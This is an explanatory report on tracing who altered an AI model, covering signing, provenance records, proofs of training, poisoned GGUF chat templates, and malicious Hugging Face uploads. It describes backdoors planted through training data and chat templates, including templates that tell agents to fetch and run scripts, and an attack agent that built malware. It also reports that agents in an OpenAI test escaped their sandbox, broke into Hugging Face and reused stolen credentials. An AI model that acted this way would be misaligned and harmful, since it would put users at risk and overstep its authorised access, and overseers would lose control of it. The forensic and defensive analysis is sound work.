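A signature does not show that a model is safe. Meiklejohn and colleagues say that users cannot learn from a signature alone what a model does or how it was produced. A developer can train a backdoor into a model and sign it, or sign a model without knowing that its training data was poisoned. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif notes that Sigstore does not cover the origin of the training data or the answers a model gives; both need separate records.

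Anyone can sign a copy of anyone else's model. The Red Hat tester signed a copy of IBM's Granite with a personal login. An impostor can also upload a malicious model under a name that resembles a famous one and sign it. The signature will be valid for the impostor's account, so it protects users only if they know which account should have signed the model.

The same care applies to a hub's "signed" label. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows the label on a page for Llama 3.1 in the NGC Catalog, NVIDIA's model hub. Meta developed Llama 3.1, but users check the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so a match shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published. An investigator would need hashes from Meta to confirm that NVIDIA had received the files unaltered.

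Sigstore's short-lived keys leave little for a thief to steal, but someone who takes over the publisher's account with a stolen login can request a new certificate. The log would then show a valid signature from the right account, and only the real owner could say that they had not made it. If uploading and signing use separate logins, a thief with one of the leaked Hugging Face tokens could replace the 4-bit assistant but could not sign the replacement as its owner.

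A signature also doesn't show the path a file took. If a publisher uploads the same signed file to two hubs, both copies carry the same signature. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that Sigstore's log shows who signed a file but not which site distributed it. If the host of the coding assistant claimed to have downloaded the files from a particular hub, the signature could not confirm or refute the claim.

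Signing eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model only if users verify the files themselves, against an account they already trust. CoSAI's claim that signing "completely" eliminates this risk depends on that condition. Some users will rely on the hub's label instead, which Sigstore treats as a legitimate choice, but a dishonest or compromised hub could display the label on any model.

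### Who signs models in 2026

Hugging Face lets publishers sign commits, the individual changes recorded in a repository's history, but very few did so early on. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) examined about 261,000 commits in data up to September 2023. Publishers had signed 253 of them, and only 57 of the signatures were valid. The site did not publish the signers' public keys, so the researchers could not find out why the others failed. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that under 2% of Hugging Face models had signed commits.

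A valid commit signature is weaker evidence than a signed manifest because it covers only one set of changes, and a repository can mix signed and unsigned commits. An investigator might be able to confirm who uploaded the weights but not who later edited the template.

The hub's rules seem to matter most in whether publishers sign their files. Schorlemmer and colleagues also studied Maven Central, the main public store of components for the Java programming language, which has required signatures since 2005. Publishers there had signed 95.3% of recent files, and 76% of those signatures were valid. News of major cyberattacks had no visible effect on signing at any of the four sites the researchers studied.

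Signing has since become easier, and a few large publishers now do it routinely. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in the NGC Catalog since March 2025, and describes itself as the first major hub operator to do so. It signs just before publication, so its signatures do not show whether a change happened during training or during packaging. IBM signs every version of Granite 4.0 that it releases on Hugging Face, according to IBM's *granite 4 bets big on small models*.

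OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, a model hub owned by Google, automatically signed each model during upload using the uploader's Kaggle identity, then checked the signature and displayed the result. This takes almost no effort from publishers. However, someone who broke into a publisher's account and uploaded a model would presumably get a valid signature too, and the signature can't reveal changes made before the upload.

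In ordinary software, automatic signing can increase the share of signed changes without identifying many people. *Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026) analysed 5.87 billion public commits and found signatures on 17.59%, many of them from platforms. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, uses one key to sign changes that people make through its website, and that key alone was linked to 30 million author names. Only 0.74% of authors had signed with a personal key.

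Nobody appears to have published a newer count of signed models on Hugging Face. The known examples are mostly large companies signing their own releases, not the converters whose versions many people run. A missing signature on the 4-bit files in the coding-assistant example would therefore not be suspicious, and an investigator would have to look for other records of what the third party did.

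## Records of how a model was trained and processed

To find out what a party did to a model, an investigator needs a record of which files and data went in, which program ran and what came out. Such records differ mainly in how much the investigator has to take on trust. A model card is only as reliable as its author. Signed build records, data logs and secure hardware shift some of that trust to a computer system, its administrators or a chip maker. The strictest proofs of training depend on little besides mathematics, but they are slow. None of these records shows whether the data was harmless, so a fine-tuner who unknowingly trained on a poisoned dataset could have a perfect record.

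### Model cards and bills of materials

Model cards are often vague about training data, preprocessing and hardware, as Meiklejohn and colleagues note. Nobody verifies a card, so it can't prove its writer's innocence, though it can be evidence against them. Suppose the third party in the coding-assistant example describes its upload as a plain 4-bit conversion of the fine-tuner's model. If comparing the two models shows that somebody also trained the upload further, the third party either hid this or started from a different file than the one named on the card.

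A bill of materials lists a product's components in a format that software can read. The software industry mainly uses two formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP, and both now have fields for models and datasets. Sharif (2026) points out in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* that these formats document a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. Investigators can still use them to find out whom to ask. If a public dataset turns out to contain examples with disabled certificate checks, companies can search their bills of materials for models that list it, and a fine-tuner whose list includes it becomes a suspect entry point. A fine-tuner whose list omits the dataset may still have used it, since fine-tuners compile these lists themselves.

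### Signed build records

Software companies also keep records while they turn source code into a finished program. With in-toto, an open-source framework for such records, a project's owner lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record containing the hashes of its input and output files. A program then checks that each step's input matches the previous step's output. If the converter's input in the coding-assistant example doesn't match the fine-tuner's output, either somebody changed the files between the two steps or the converter used other files.

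A dishonest converter could still sign a false record. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of security requirements for building software, reduces this risk by changing who writes the record. At its lowest build level, the publisher only has to provide a record. At the next level, the service that runs the build creates and signs the record. The third level also requires the service to prevent its users from accessing its signing key.

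A signed build record for a model would contain the hashes of the base weights, the training code, the dataset and the finished weights. An engineer who wanted to hide an extra dataset would have to get the system that runs the training to leave it out of the record. The record can therefore help to clear an engineer, but not the people who administer that system. Its usefulness also depends on which files the system hashes. In the ByteDance case, a team member found altered code on a single machine, so a record that covered only the official copy of the code would have looked normal.

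Sharif proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to each answer the model gives. Each record would contain the hash of the one before. The record of a conversion would identify the original file, the converted file and the conversion program, and give the rounding error for each layer. Unusually large errors may mean somebody altered a layer during conversion. An investigator who has both files can measure the errors without trusting the converter. The proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard, and was due to expire in October 2026.

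### Committing to a training dataset

A trainer can publish a single hash that fixes the contents of a dataset without revealing them. Meiklejohn and colleagues do this with a Merkle tree, the same kind of tree of hashes that Sigstore uses for its log. In a simplified version, suppose a fine-tuner has four training examples, which in alphabetical order are A, C, F and K. A program hashes each example with its position, then combines the hashes in pairs:

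*h*₁ = *H*(1 ‖ A), *h*₂ = *H*(2 ‖ C), *h*₃ = *H*(3 ‖ F), *h*₄ = *H*(4 ‖ K)

*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)

*root* = *H*(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄)

The fine-tuner publishes only the root. To prove later that F is in the dataset, the fine-tuner reveals F, its position, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. Anyone can then compute *h*₃, *h*₃₄ and the root, and compare the result with the published root. To prove that D is absent, the fine-tuner shows in the same way that C is in position 2 and F is in position 3. Because the list is sorted, D would have to be between them, but there is no position between 2 and 3.

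The full design bases each entry's position on its content, so a checker doesn't have to trust the sorting. It also avoids revealing neighbours such as C and F. The trainer uses a secret key to scramble the order in a way others can verify, and mixes a random number into each hash. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, while creating or checking a proof took tens of microseconds.

A dishonest trainer can still leave the poisoned examples out of the tree and train on them anyway, list harmless data that it never used, or edit the weights after training. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment alone doesn't show which data the trainer used. A proof of absence also covers only an exact example, so it is still valid if the dataset contains that example with one character changed.

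The commitment is most useful as evidence against the party that made it. If the fine-tuner published its root before anyone complained, it can't replace the dataset afterwards without changing the root. Finding an outsider's poisoned examples in the tree would support the theory that they entered during fine-tuning, and would give investigators a reason to look for the outsider. A proof that the examples are absent helps to clear the fine-tuner only if the fine-tuner listed all of its training data.

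### Logging everything that goes into training

Davidson wants AI companies to make that list complete. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, sets out a three-part "Plan A" for stopping an attacker from making advanced models secretly loyal. Companies would prevent anyone from swapping a widely used model or its prompt, audit each model after training, and track all the training data in a tamper-proof way. They could then filter the data before training, or keep it to help with the audits.

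Plan B leaves out the data tracking, and Plan C consists of the audits alone. Davidson suspects the leading companies are still at Plan C and expects that Plan B will not be enough in the end. However, Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time such attacks could be catastrophic, because AI could speed up the engineering work by then.

Under the approach Banerjee and Aarne describe, companies would keep training data on write-once storage, require several people to approve changes, and regularly rehash the data to check that it hasn't changed. They would also log every filter they applied, the source and date of each web page, and which model wrote each synthetic example. Recording the model matters because it can pass a trait to another model, especially one with the same base, through text that appears unrelated to the trait. Investigators could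 use a log this detailed to tell whether data came from a contractor, a web page, or an employee.

The main objection is that the attacker may control the log. Forethought lists insiders among the possible attackers, and Banerjee and Aarne observe that junior researchers who work on training have direct access to the data and weights, with less visibility than executives. A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to include the hash of each entry in the next, so that changing an old entry changes all the later hashes. An insider who can rewrite the entire log can recompute those hashes and hide the change, unless somebody outside the company already has a copy of the latest hash to compare.

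Regularly sending that hash to an outside organisation would solve this problem, and requiring two people to approve each entry would make it harder for an employee to act alone. Neither measure stops somebody from feeding data to the model without logging it. A log that only the developer controls is therefore better evidence against an individual employee or supplier than in favour of the developer.

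A complete log may also contain poisoned data that nobody recognises. Davidson suggests that an attacker with access to a half-trained model might use it to design poisoned examples that look harmless.

Ideally, investigators would also have a copy of the weights after every training step, so they could see when a behaviour appeared. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to create major storage problems. Saving a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights after each of 100,000 steps would require 1.6 petabytes, not counting the other information needed to repeat a step.

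### Secure hardware

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps a program and its data out of reach of the machine's owner. The processor can sign a statement identifying the program running there. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest training models in such environments, which could compute the commitment to the dataset and attest that it is correct. They leave developing this idea to future work.

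Such an attestation would help clear the trainer's staff of using hidden data. The people who wrote the declared data and the training program would remain under suspicion, because the hardware would run a program with a backdoor just as it would any other. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes trusted execution environments as fast, but notes that users must trust the chip maker and the design of the protected area.

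### Why a repeated training run gives different weights

An investigator can check a trainer's account by repeating the training and comparing the weights. The two sets of weights seldom match exactly on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding after each addition can change the total. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded down. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

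Training involves a huge number of long sums. A GPU splits each sum among thousands of parallel units, and different hardware combines the results in different orders, which can slightly change the total. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so these small differences carry forward.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes. Some chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, and chips from different makers produce different random numbers from the same starting value. Changing the number of GPUs can change the order of the training data. The researchers distinguish determinism, where the same machine gives the same result every time, from reproducibility, where different kinds of machines give identical results. PyTorch, a widely used program for training models, has a deterministic mode, but according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels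 with Tensor Core* (2026), its guarantee covers only one release on one platform.

Someone who repeats a training run therefore has to allow for small differences, and an attacker can try to hide a change within that allowance. An attacker can also make the run harder to repeat, which the ByteDance intern's former colleagues say the intern did.

### Checking a run by repeating parts of it

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a "proof of training data" that tolerates these differences. The trainer gives a trusted checker the data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints, and the checker looks for signs that the trainer fabricated any of them.

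A dishonest trainer might try to construct a harmless dataset that seems to lead to the real final weights. It could start from weights close to the final ones, or arrange fake examples so that each training step moves in the right direction. To prevent this, the protocol computes the random seed from the data:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ‖ *H*(*d*₂) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*d*ₙ) ‖ *r*),

where the *d*s are the training examples and *r* is a random number that the trainer chooses. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single example therefore changes both and ruins the plan.

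The checker also tests whether the model has memorised the data. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the researchers define memorisation as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss of *W* on held-out text − loss of *W* on *d*,

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. In their experiments, memorisation was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the example. If the peak is missing or in the wrong place, the trainer's account is probably false. Testing 1% of the examples costs about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

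The checker repeats the training only for suspicious segments. Let *W*ᵢ₋₁ and *W*ᵢ be the reported checkpoints before and after a segment, and *Ŵ*ᵢ the result of repeating it. The error is the distance between *Ŵ*ᵢ and *W*ᵢ, divided by the average distance that the two versions moved from *W*ᵢ₋₁:

‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖).

The checker accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen threshold.

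The researchers tested these methods mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They detected a record that joined two separate training runs, a record with invented checkpoints, and false claims that the trainer had used data it had skipped. The memorisation test can't reveal secretly added data, because the checker doesn't know which examples to try. But when the researchers added 5% unreported computer code to one segment, the weights moved unusually far, and repeating that segment of training confirmed the discrepancy.

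Small additions can escape both tests, and Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. This is a serious limitation because a backdoor may need very little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Passing the tests could clear a fine-tuner of using a substantially different dataset, but not of adding a few hundred examples that disable certificate checks. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data isn't known in advance. It also requires the trainer to show the checker its confidential data.

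Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, designed a method specifically for backdoors, called Proof-of-Training-Steps. An auditor checks the work as it happens:

1. The trainer carries out one training step and reports the new weights, the examples and the settings.
2. The auditor starts from the same earlier weights and repeats the step, but updates only the last layer or last few layers.
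3. The auditor measures how far those layers differ from the trainer's version. If the distance exceeds what honest repetitions produce, the auditor rejects the step.

The researchers fine-tuned four small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights to refuse ordinary requests or answer dangerous ones when a trigger was present. When 10% of the examples in a training step were poisoned and the trainer claimed they were clean, checking only the last layer revealed a difference in three of the four models. In Llama 3.2-1B, the difference appeared only when 50% of the examples were poisoned, although checking more layers helped. The refusal attack at 10% poisoning also worked best in this model, succeeding 56.4% of the time. Checking could be up to three times as fast as training.

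The researchers did not test lower shares of poisoned data. If an attacker spread 250 documents over a long training run, poisoned data would make up far less than 10% of the data in each step. The method also assumes that the trainer and auditor have identical hardware, and it works poorly for LoRA because LoRA does not change the layers that the auditor checks.

A trainer who honestly reports the training data will pass the audit even if some examples are poisoned, because the auditor trains on the same examples and gets the same result. Proof-of-Training-Steps can therefore implicate a trainer who lies about the data, or help to clear one who told the truth, but it can't clear the people who wrote the data.

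### Training that others can repeat exactly

If training were fully reproducible, checkers would not need to allow for any difference. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a model with 1.61 billion weights this way. On every machine, their software adds numbers in a fixed order, uses the same rounding convention and treats the smallest numbers as zero. It computes each random number directly from the seed and a position, so the result doesn't depend on how the hardware divides the work. The order of the training data also stays the same however many GPUs are used.

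Gensyn published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can use its auditing tool to repeat a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor, and the result should match bit for bit. Repeating the whole run on one machine is not feasible, so Gensyn plans to have many people check different steps.

How much this proves depends on how many steps the auditors check. If the trainer lied about one step out of *N*, auditors who check *k* different steps at random will find it with probability *k*/*N*, so checking half the steps leaves an even chance of missing it. If they check every step and all of them pass, they can rule out secret changes by the trainer during training, and an investigator can search the published data for the cause of any bad behaviour.

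Large developers have made progress on determinism too. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, the training system for DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic from end to end. That should help DeepSeek investigate its own training, but outsiders would still need the data and possibly the same hardware. Fixing the order of calculations also makes computation slower. In one project that fixed the order for running models, matrix multiplication, which is most of the computation, became about 20% slower.

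### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights. The trainer turns the calculation into a very large set of equations and commits to the numbers in them. The checker sends random challenges, and a trainer whose numbers don't satisfy the equations has a negligible chance of answering them all correctly. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds of questions and answers. For more complicated functions, the trainer proves that each input-output pair it used appears in a public table.

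Checking such a proof takes seconds or less, but creating one is slow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it is long, often involves randomness, and builds on its own earlier results. The proof must account for every intermediate number. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step for a model with 7 billion weights used a total of 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory, and that the work fitted on one GPU only because the program handled the layers one at a time.

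*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that all three parts of a LoRA training step were computed correctly: the model's prediction, the calculation of how to adjust the adapter, and the adjustment itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also ties each step to a committed dataset and a set of rules, so that the trainer can't use unapproved examples, skip steps or change the settings unnoticed. The table compares these systems with two earlier ones, Kaizen and ZKAudit, and a newer one, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The tests used different hardware and settings, so the times are only roughly comparable.

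| System | What it proves | Number of weights | Time to create the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| zkLoRA | One LoRA step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA step under declared rules | Not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on an auditor's examples | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds |

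With zkLoRA, proving a training step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. Proving 1,000 steps one after another would take about 34 to 69 hours, which a fine-tuner might accept for an important model. Proving the full training of a large base model is not feasible. The largest model in the table has about one-eightieth as many weights as Kimi K2.5, and at that size the proofs of training cover only an adapter.

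If the coding assistant's fine-tuner had used LoRA and proved every step, an investigator could rule out hidden training data at that stage. But the proof would still be valid if a stranger had poisoned the declared dataset. These proof systems also convert the weights to whole numbers or a similar format, so the investigator would have to confirm that the published files correspond to the version in the proof.

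ZKAudit lets auditors search a dataset that the trainer wants to keep secret. The trainer first commits to the data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later request the result of a calculation they choose, such as how many examples contain both the company's name and a disabled certificate check. The result could point to the training data as the source of the change, but ZKAudit's proofs of training cover only very small models.

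Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove the training by proving only how the finished model behaves. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. The times in the table are sums of separately measured operations, not measurements of a complete proof. The proof does not show how the model was trained, but it could still help to locate a change. A developer that keeps its weights secret could prove that its base model was unlikely to disable certificate checks in code for the company. That would suggest that the behaviour entered later, provided the auditor's texts included whatever triggers it.

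## Evidence in published model files and repositories

Most converters don't sign their files or record enough for anyone to repeat their work. An investigator can still examine the published files and the repository's history without any company's help. This evidence is good for connecting a change to an account, because a hub accepts uploads only from a logged-in user and normally keeps earlier versions of the files. It is much weaker for identifying the person who used the account.

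### What a repository records

Hugging Face's repositories use Git, which tracks changes to files. Each commit records which files changed, along with a name, a date and a short message. An investigator can download every version and test it. If the first version of the 4-bit coding assistant writes safe code and the second disables certificate checks for one company, the second upload brought the behaviour into the repository, and the investigator can concentrate on the files that changed.

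Some of these details are easy to fake. The name and date in a Git commit come from the uploader's computer, and the owner of a repository can rewrite its history. The hub's login records are more reliable, but outsiders can't see them. Copies that other people made at the time are useful because the uploader can't edit them.

A harmful version may also be online only briefly, and an investigator who looks only at the repository's current files would then miss it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws that Zafran Security found in Diffusers, Hugging Face's software for loading image generators. The software checked a repository's settings in one request and loaded the model in another, about 0.3 seconds later. If the settings changed in between, code from the repository could run unchecked. Zafran noted that the owner of a popular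 repository could publish a harmful setting for a moment, restore the old one and still affect some users by chance. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in May 2026.

An account's age and its other uploads can provide leads, but attackers can prepare both. In late November 2026, the software company JFrog found 175 Hugging Face accounts with 3,501 pages that led visitors to malware. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, most of the accounts had been created the previous year, but all the pages appeared on a single day. A search for new accounts would have missed most of these.

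### The parts of a model file

People who run models on their own computers mostly use GGUF files. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million of them, about 89.5% of the quantized models on the site, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026).

The security researcher Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains how such a file is laid out. It starts with a header and general information, including the chat template. Next comes a table of the model's tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up the weights, and then the weights themselves. If the weights begin at byte *s*, and tensor *i* starts *o*ᵢ bytes after that and is *n*ᵢ bytes long, the model ends at

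*E* = *s* + maxᵢ(*o*ᵢ + *n*ᵢ).

Programs that run the model ignore everything after *E*. If a file continues well beyond that point, somebody has probably added data to it. The extra data can't affect the model's answers, but it could be a hidden program. Safetensors, another common format, prevents this because its loader rejects any file that the declared tensors don't fill exactly.

A GGUF file holds the template and the weights together, so a mismatch in the file's hash doesn't show which of them changed. To find out, an investigator can hash the weights separately and compare the templates as text.

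Investigators can compare the template with the one in the developer's original release, and also with those in other people's conversions. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 different templates among the 1.8 million files, so one that appears in a single repository is unusual. It may still be harmless, since converters sometimes edit a template to fix an error.

### Backdoors in the chat template

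Fogel and colleagues built backdoors that consist only of a changed template. The attacker leaves the model's weights unchanged and publishes them with the new template, which works like the original until a chosen phrase appears in the user's message. The template then adds a hidden instruction to the model's input.

The researchers tested this on eighteen models from seven families, using four programs to run them. The trigger lowered the models' average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%, and the researchers measured no loss of quality when it was absent. Hugging Face's automatic security scans did not flag the files.

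This kind of change is easier to locate than most. If a suspect file has the same weights as a clean one but a different template, training and fine-tuning can't explain the difference. Somebody changed the template while converting and packaging the file, or later during distribution or hosting. A fine-tuner who also packaged the GGUF file could still have made the change.

The investigator also has to show that the template causes the harm. In the coding-assistant example, they could run the 4-bit weights twice, once with the template from the converter's file and once with the fine-tuner's original. If the certificate checks disappear only with the converter's template, that template is responsible. If they disappear with both templates, the cause may be in the weights, which have to be examined with other methods.

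### Five malicious models in November 2026

On 26 November 2026 Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the following day. One person can download a file several times, so fewer people may have been affected. The scan looked for suspicious templates and for data after the weights. It could not detect a backdoor in the weights, so five is not an estimate of how many altered models the site holds.

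An account called Mir2k had published two of the models. Each file contained, after the weights, a Windows program that gives an outsider control of the computer. The templates were clean until 26 November, when the account replaced them with ones that made the models begin every answer with a command for the user to run. The command would extract the hidden program and start it.

Sources give different dates for the first upload. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) dates the account's repositories to 22 November, while HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a summary of a Japanese news report, dates the two uploads to 14 and 16 November. Either way, the trigger came days after the program.

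Because the templates were added after the malware, people who downloaded the models before 26 November have the hidden program but not the template that would lead them to start it. The order also makes a stolen account a less likely explanation, since the files already contained malware when the account first published them. ThreatRoundup also reports that the account was new and had created 12 empty repositories named after models expected to appear soon.

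The files are also unusually good evidence of intent. The template contained a command for extracting the hidden program, so whoever wrote it knew the program was there.

The second account, timdedid, published three identical models under different names. When a message contained a common phrase, the models' template added an instruction to download and run a script, aimed at AI agents that could run commands. The script's address belonged to a hacked WordPress site, so tracing it would have led to another victim.

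In both cases the evidence showed which files were malicious and which account published them, but there were few clues to who was behind the accounts. One Mir2k file contained a folder path with a Windows user name, and there were traces of French. Either clue could have been planted, and neither account had a known link to an established group of attackers.

### An attacker who exposed the operation

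Two days before that scan, JFrog found a fake Llama model whose files contained code for stealing passwords and access keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had created it and sent that machine's secrets to a Hugging Face repository. The secrets included an OpenAI access key, a database password and a list of tasks.

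JFrog concluded from this material, with high confidence, that ARTEX, an AI agent for carrying out cyberattacks, had built, uploaded and tested the fake model. The agent was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a reseller. Five hours after the first upload, the account published another malicious model under a new name. JFrog connected the two through the account's internal number, which had not changed. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of stolen data from real victims.

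JFrog therefore identified the files, the account and the software that made them, but not the person directing the agent. The leaked access key might lead to that person if the reseller knows its customers, but that information is in the reseller's records, not the repository.

Mistakes like this one are useful, but an investigator can't count on them. Without the test run, JFrog would have had little more than a malicious file and an account with a meaningless name.

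### A copy of an OpenAI release

In April 2026 OpenAI published Privacy Filter, an open model that finds personal information in text. Within weeks, an account called Open-OSS published a repository with the same model name, an almost identical model card, and a program that downloaded password-stealing malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the security company HiddenLayer identified the repository on 7 May.

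Comparing this repository with OpenAI's shows that the card came from OpenAI but the malicious program came from an account with no connection to the company. The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer thought the attackers had almost certainly inflated both, so the counts were no evidence that the page was trustworthy. Many of the likes probably came from automatically created accounts, according to Xakep's *Фальшивый репозиторий OpenAI в Hugging Face занял первое место в рейтинге* (2026), a report on a Russian security news site.

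The repository's history can't show exactly what each victim received. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the program looked up its next instructions on a public web page. The attackers could edit that page to deliver different malware without making a new commit.

HiddenLayer found a similar program in six more repositories, all from one other account. Xakep reports that the attackers' servers also overlapped with those of an earlier campaign on npm, a site for sharing JavaScript code. Shared servers are stronger evidence of a common operator than similar code, which anyone can copy. Investigators had linked several accounts but had not publicly named anyone behind them.

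An account can also leave the purpose of an upload unclear. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that seem to have stayed online for more than eight months. Each contained code that gave a machine at a fixed address control of the user's computer. The models did not imitate popular ones, and the company that found them thought they looked like a test of a new technique. There were signs that security researchers had uploaded them, but researchers' demonstrations don't usually expose users to this kind of harm.

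### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Outsiders can also change models at a hub. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the solutions. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

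Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous AI agent system and more than 17,000 recorded events. At the time, the company did not know which model the system used, or even whether it was an open model or one that another company hosted.

Hugging Face later published a much more detailed timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. The investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions spanning four and a half days. Much of the evidence came from an outside server that the agents had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it and matched them with its own. The investigators had to decode the logs because a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets they eventually recovered, according to noze's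 *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

This reconstruction showed what the attacker did, but OpenAI identified the attacker through its own investigation. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems led its staff to the ExploitGym tests. They traced the agents to an account on another company's storage service and found Hugging Face credentials among the files there.

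On 20 July OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident and said so publicly the next day.

Hugging Face's evidence had therefore pointed to OpenAI, but an outsider could have taken over an OpenAI server. OpenAI could connect the activity to particular test runs and models because it had the test records.

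The agents could also upload files under other people's names. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed uploads, and shared them with other agents.

HiddenLayer examined the intrusion from the outside. Its monitoring found two of the public Hugging Face repositories that the agents had used to store tools and stolen data. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes a catalogue of 544 items, of which HiddenLayer retrieved 510. The upload times spanned eight hours and 36 minutes, and HiddenLayer could reconstruct parts of the operation during that period command by command.

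The tools contained little evidence of who had made them. They included both carefully built encryption and crude scripts from the same day, so an investigator who judged the attacker's skill from one file could have badly misjudged it. HiddenLayer also acknowledged that its analysis of the files could not independently prove where they came from or establish a motive.

### "No evidence of tampering" and proof of integrity

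The intruders had extensive access to Hugging Face, which distributes millions of models, and this raises the question of whether they altered any. In its first announcement, the company said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It made a stronger claim about its own software packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run), which it said it had verified as clean.

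The two statements rest on different kinds of evidence. noze reports that Hugging Face compared the hashes of the packages and images with the expected ones. A statement that there is no evidence of tampering means only that the investigators looked and found none, so its value depends on how likely they were to notice tampering.

Suppose that the probability of tampering before the search was *p*, and that the search would have detected it with probability *d*. If the search finds nothing and false alarms are impossible, the remaining probability is

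*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*).

If the probability of tampering starts at an illustrative 5%, a search that finds nothing lowers it to about 0.5% if the search catches 90% of tampering, but only to about 4% if it catches 20%. Hugging Face's later reconstruction of the attack probably increased *d*, and its wording became firmer. The timeline stated that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets connected with the tests, and that "no other customer-facing models" were affected. This is considerably better evidence than the first announcement, but it depends on the logs being complete enough, not on a comparison of every public model with an independent copy.

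The review of Hugging Face's own code shows why the scope of such a search matters. According to noze, the review found no unauthorised commits or branches, although the agents had been able to make changes. OpenAI reports that the agents did modify one private code repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but that it never became part of the released software and the branch was later deleted. The two accounts are consistent if the review covered only what remained in the code, but not if it was meant to cover everything that had happened.

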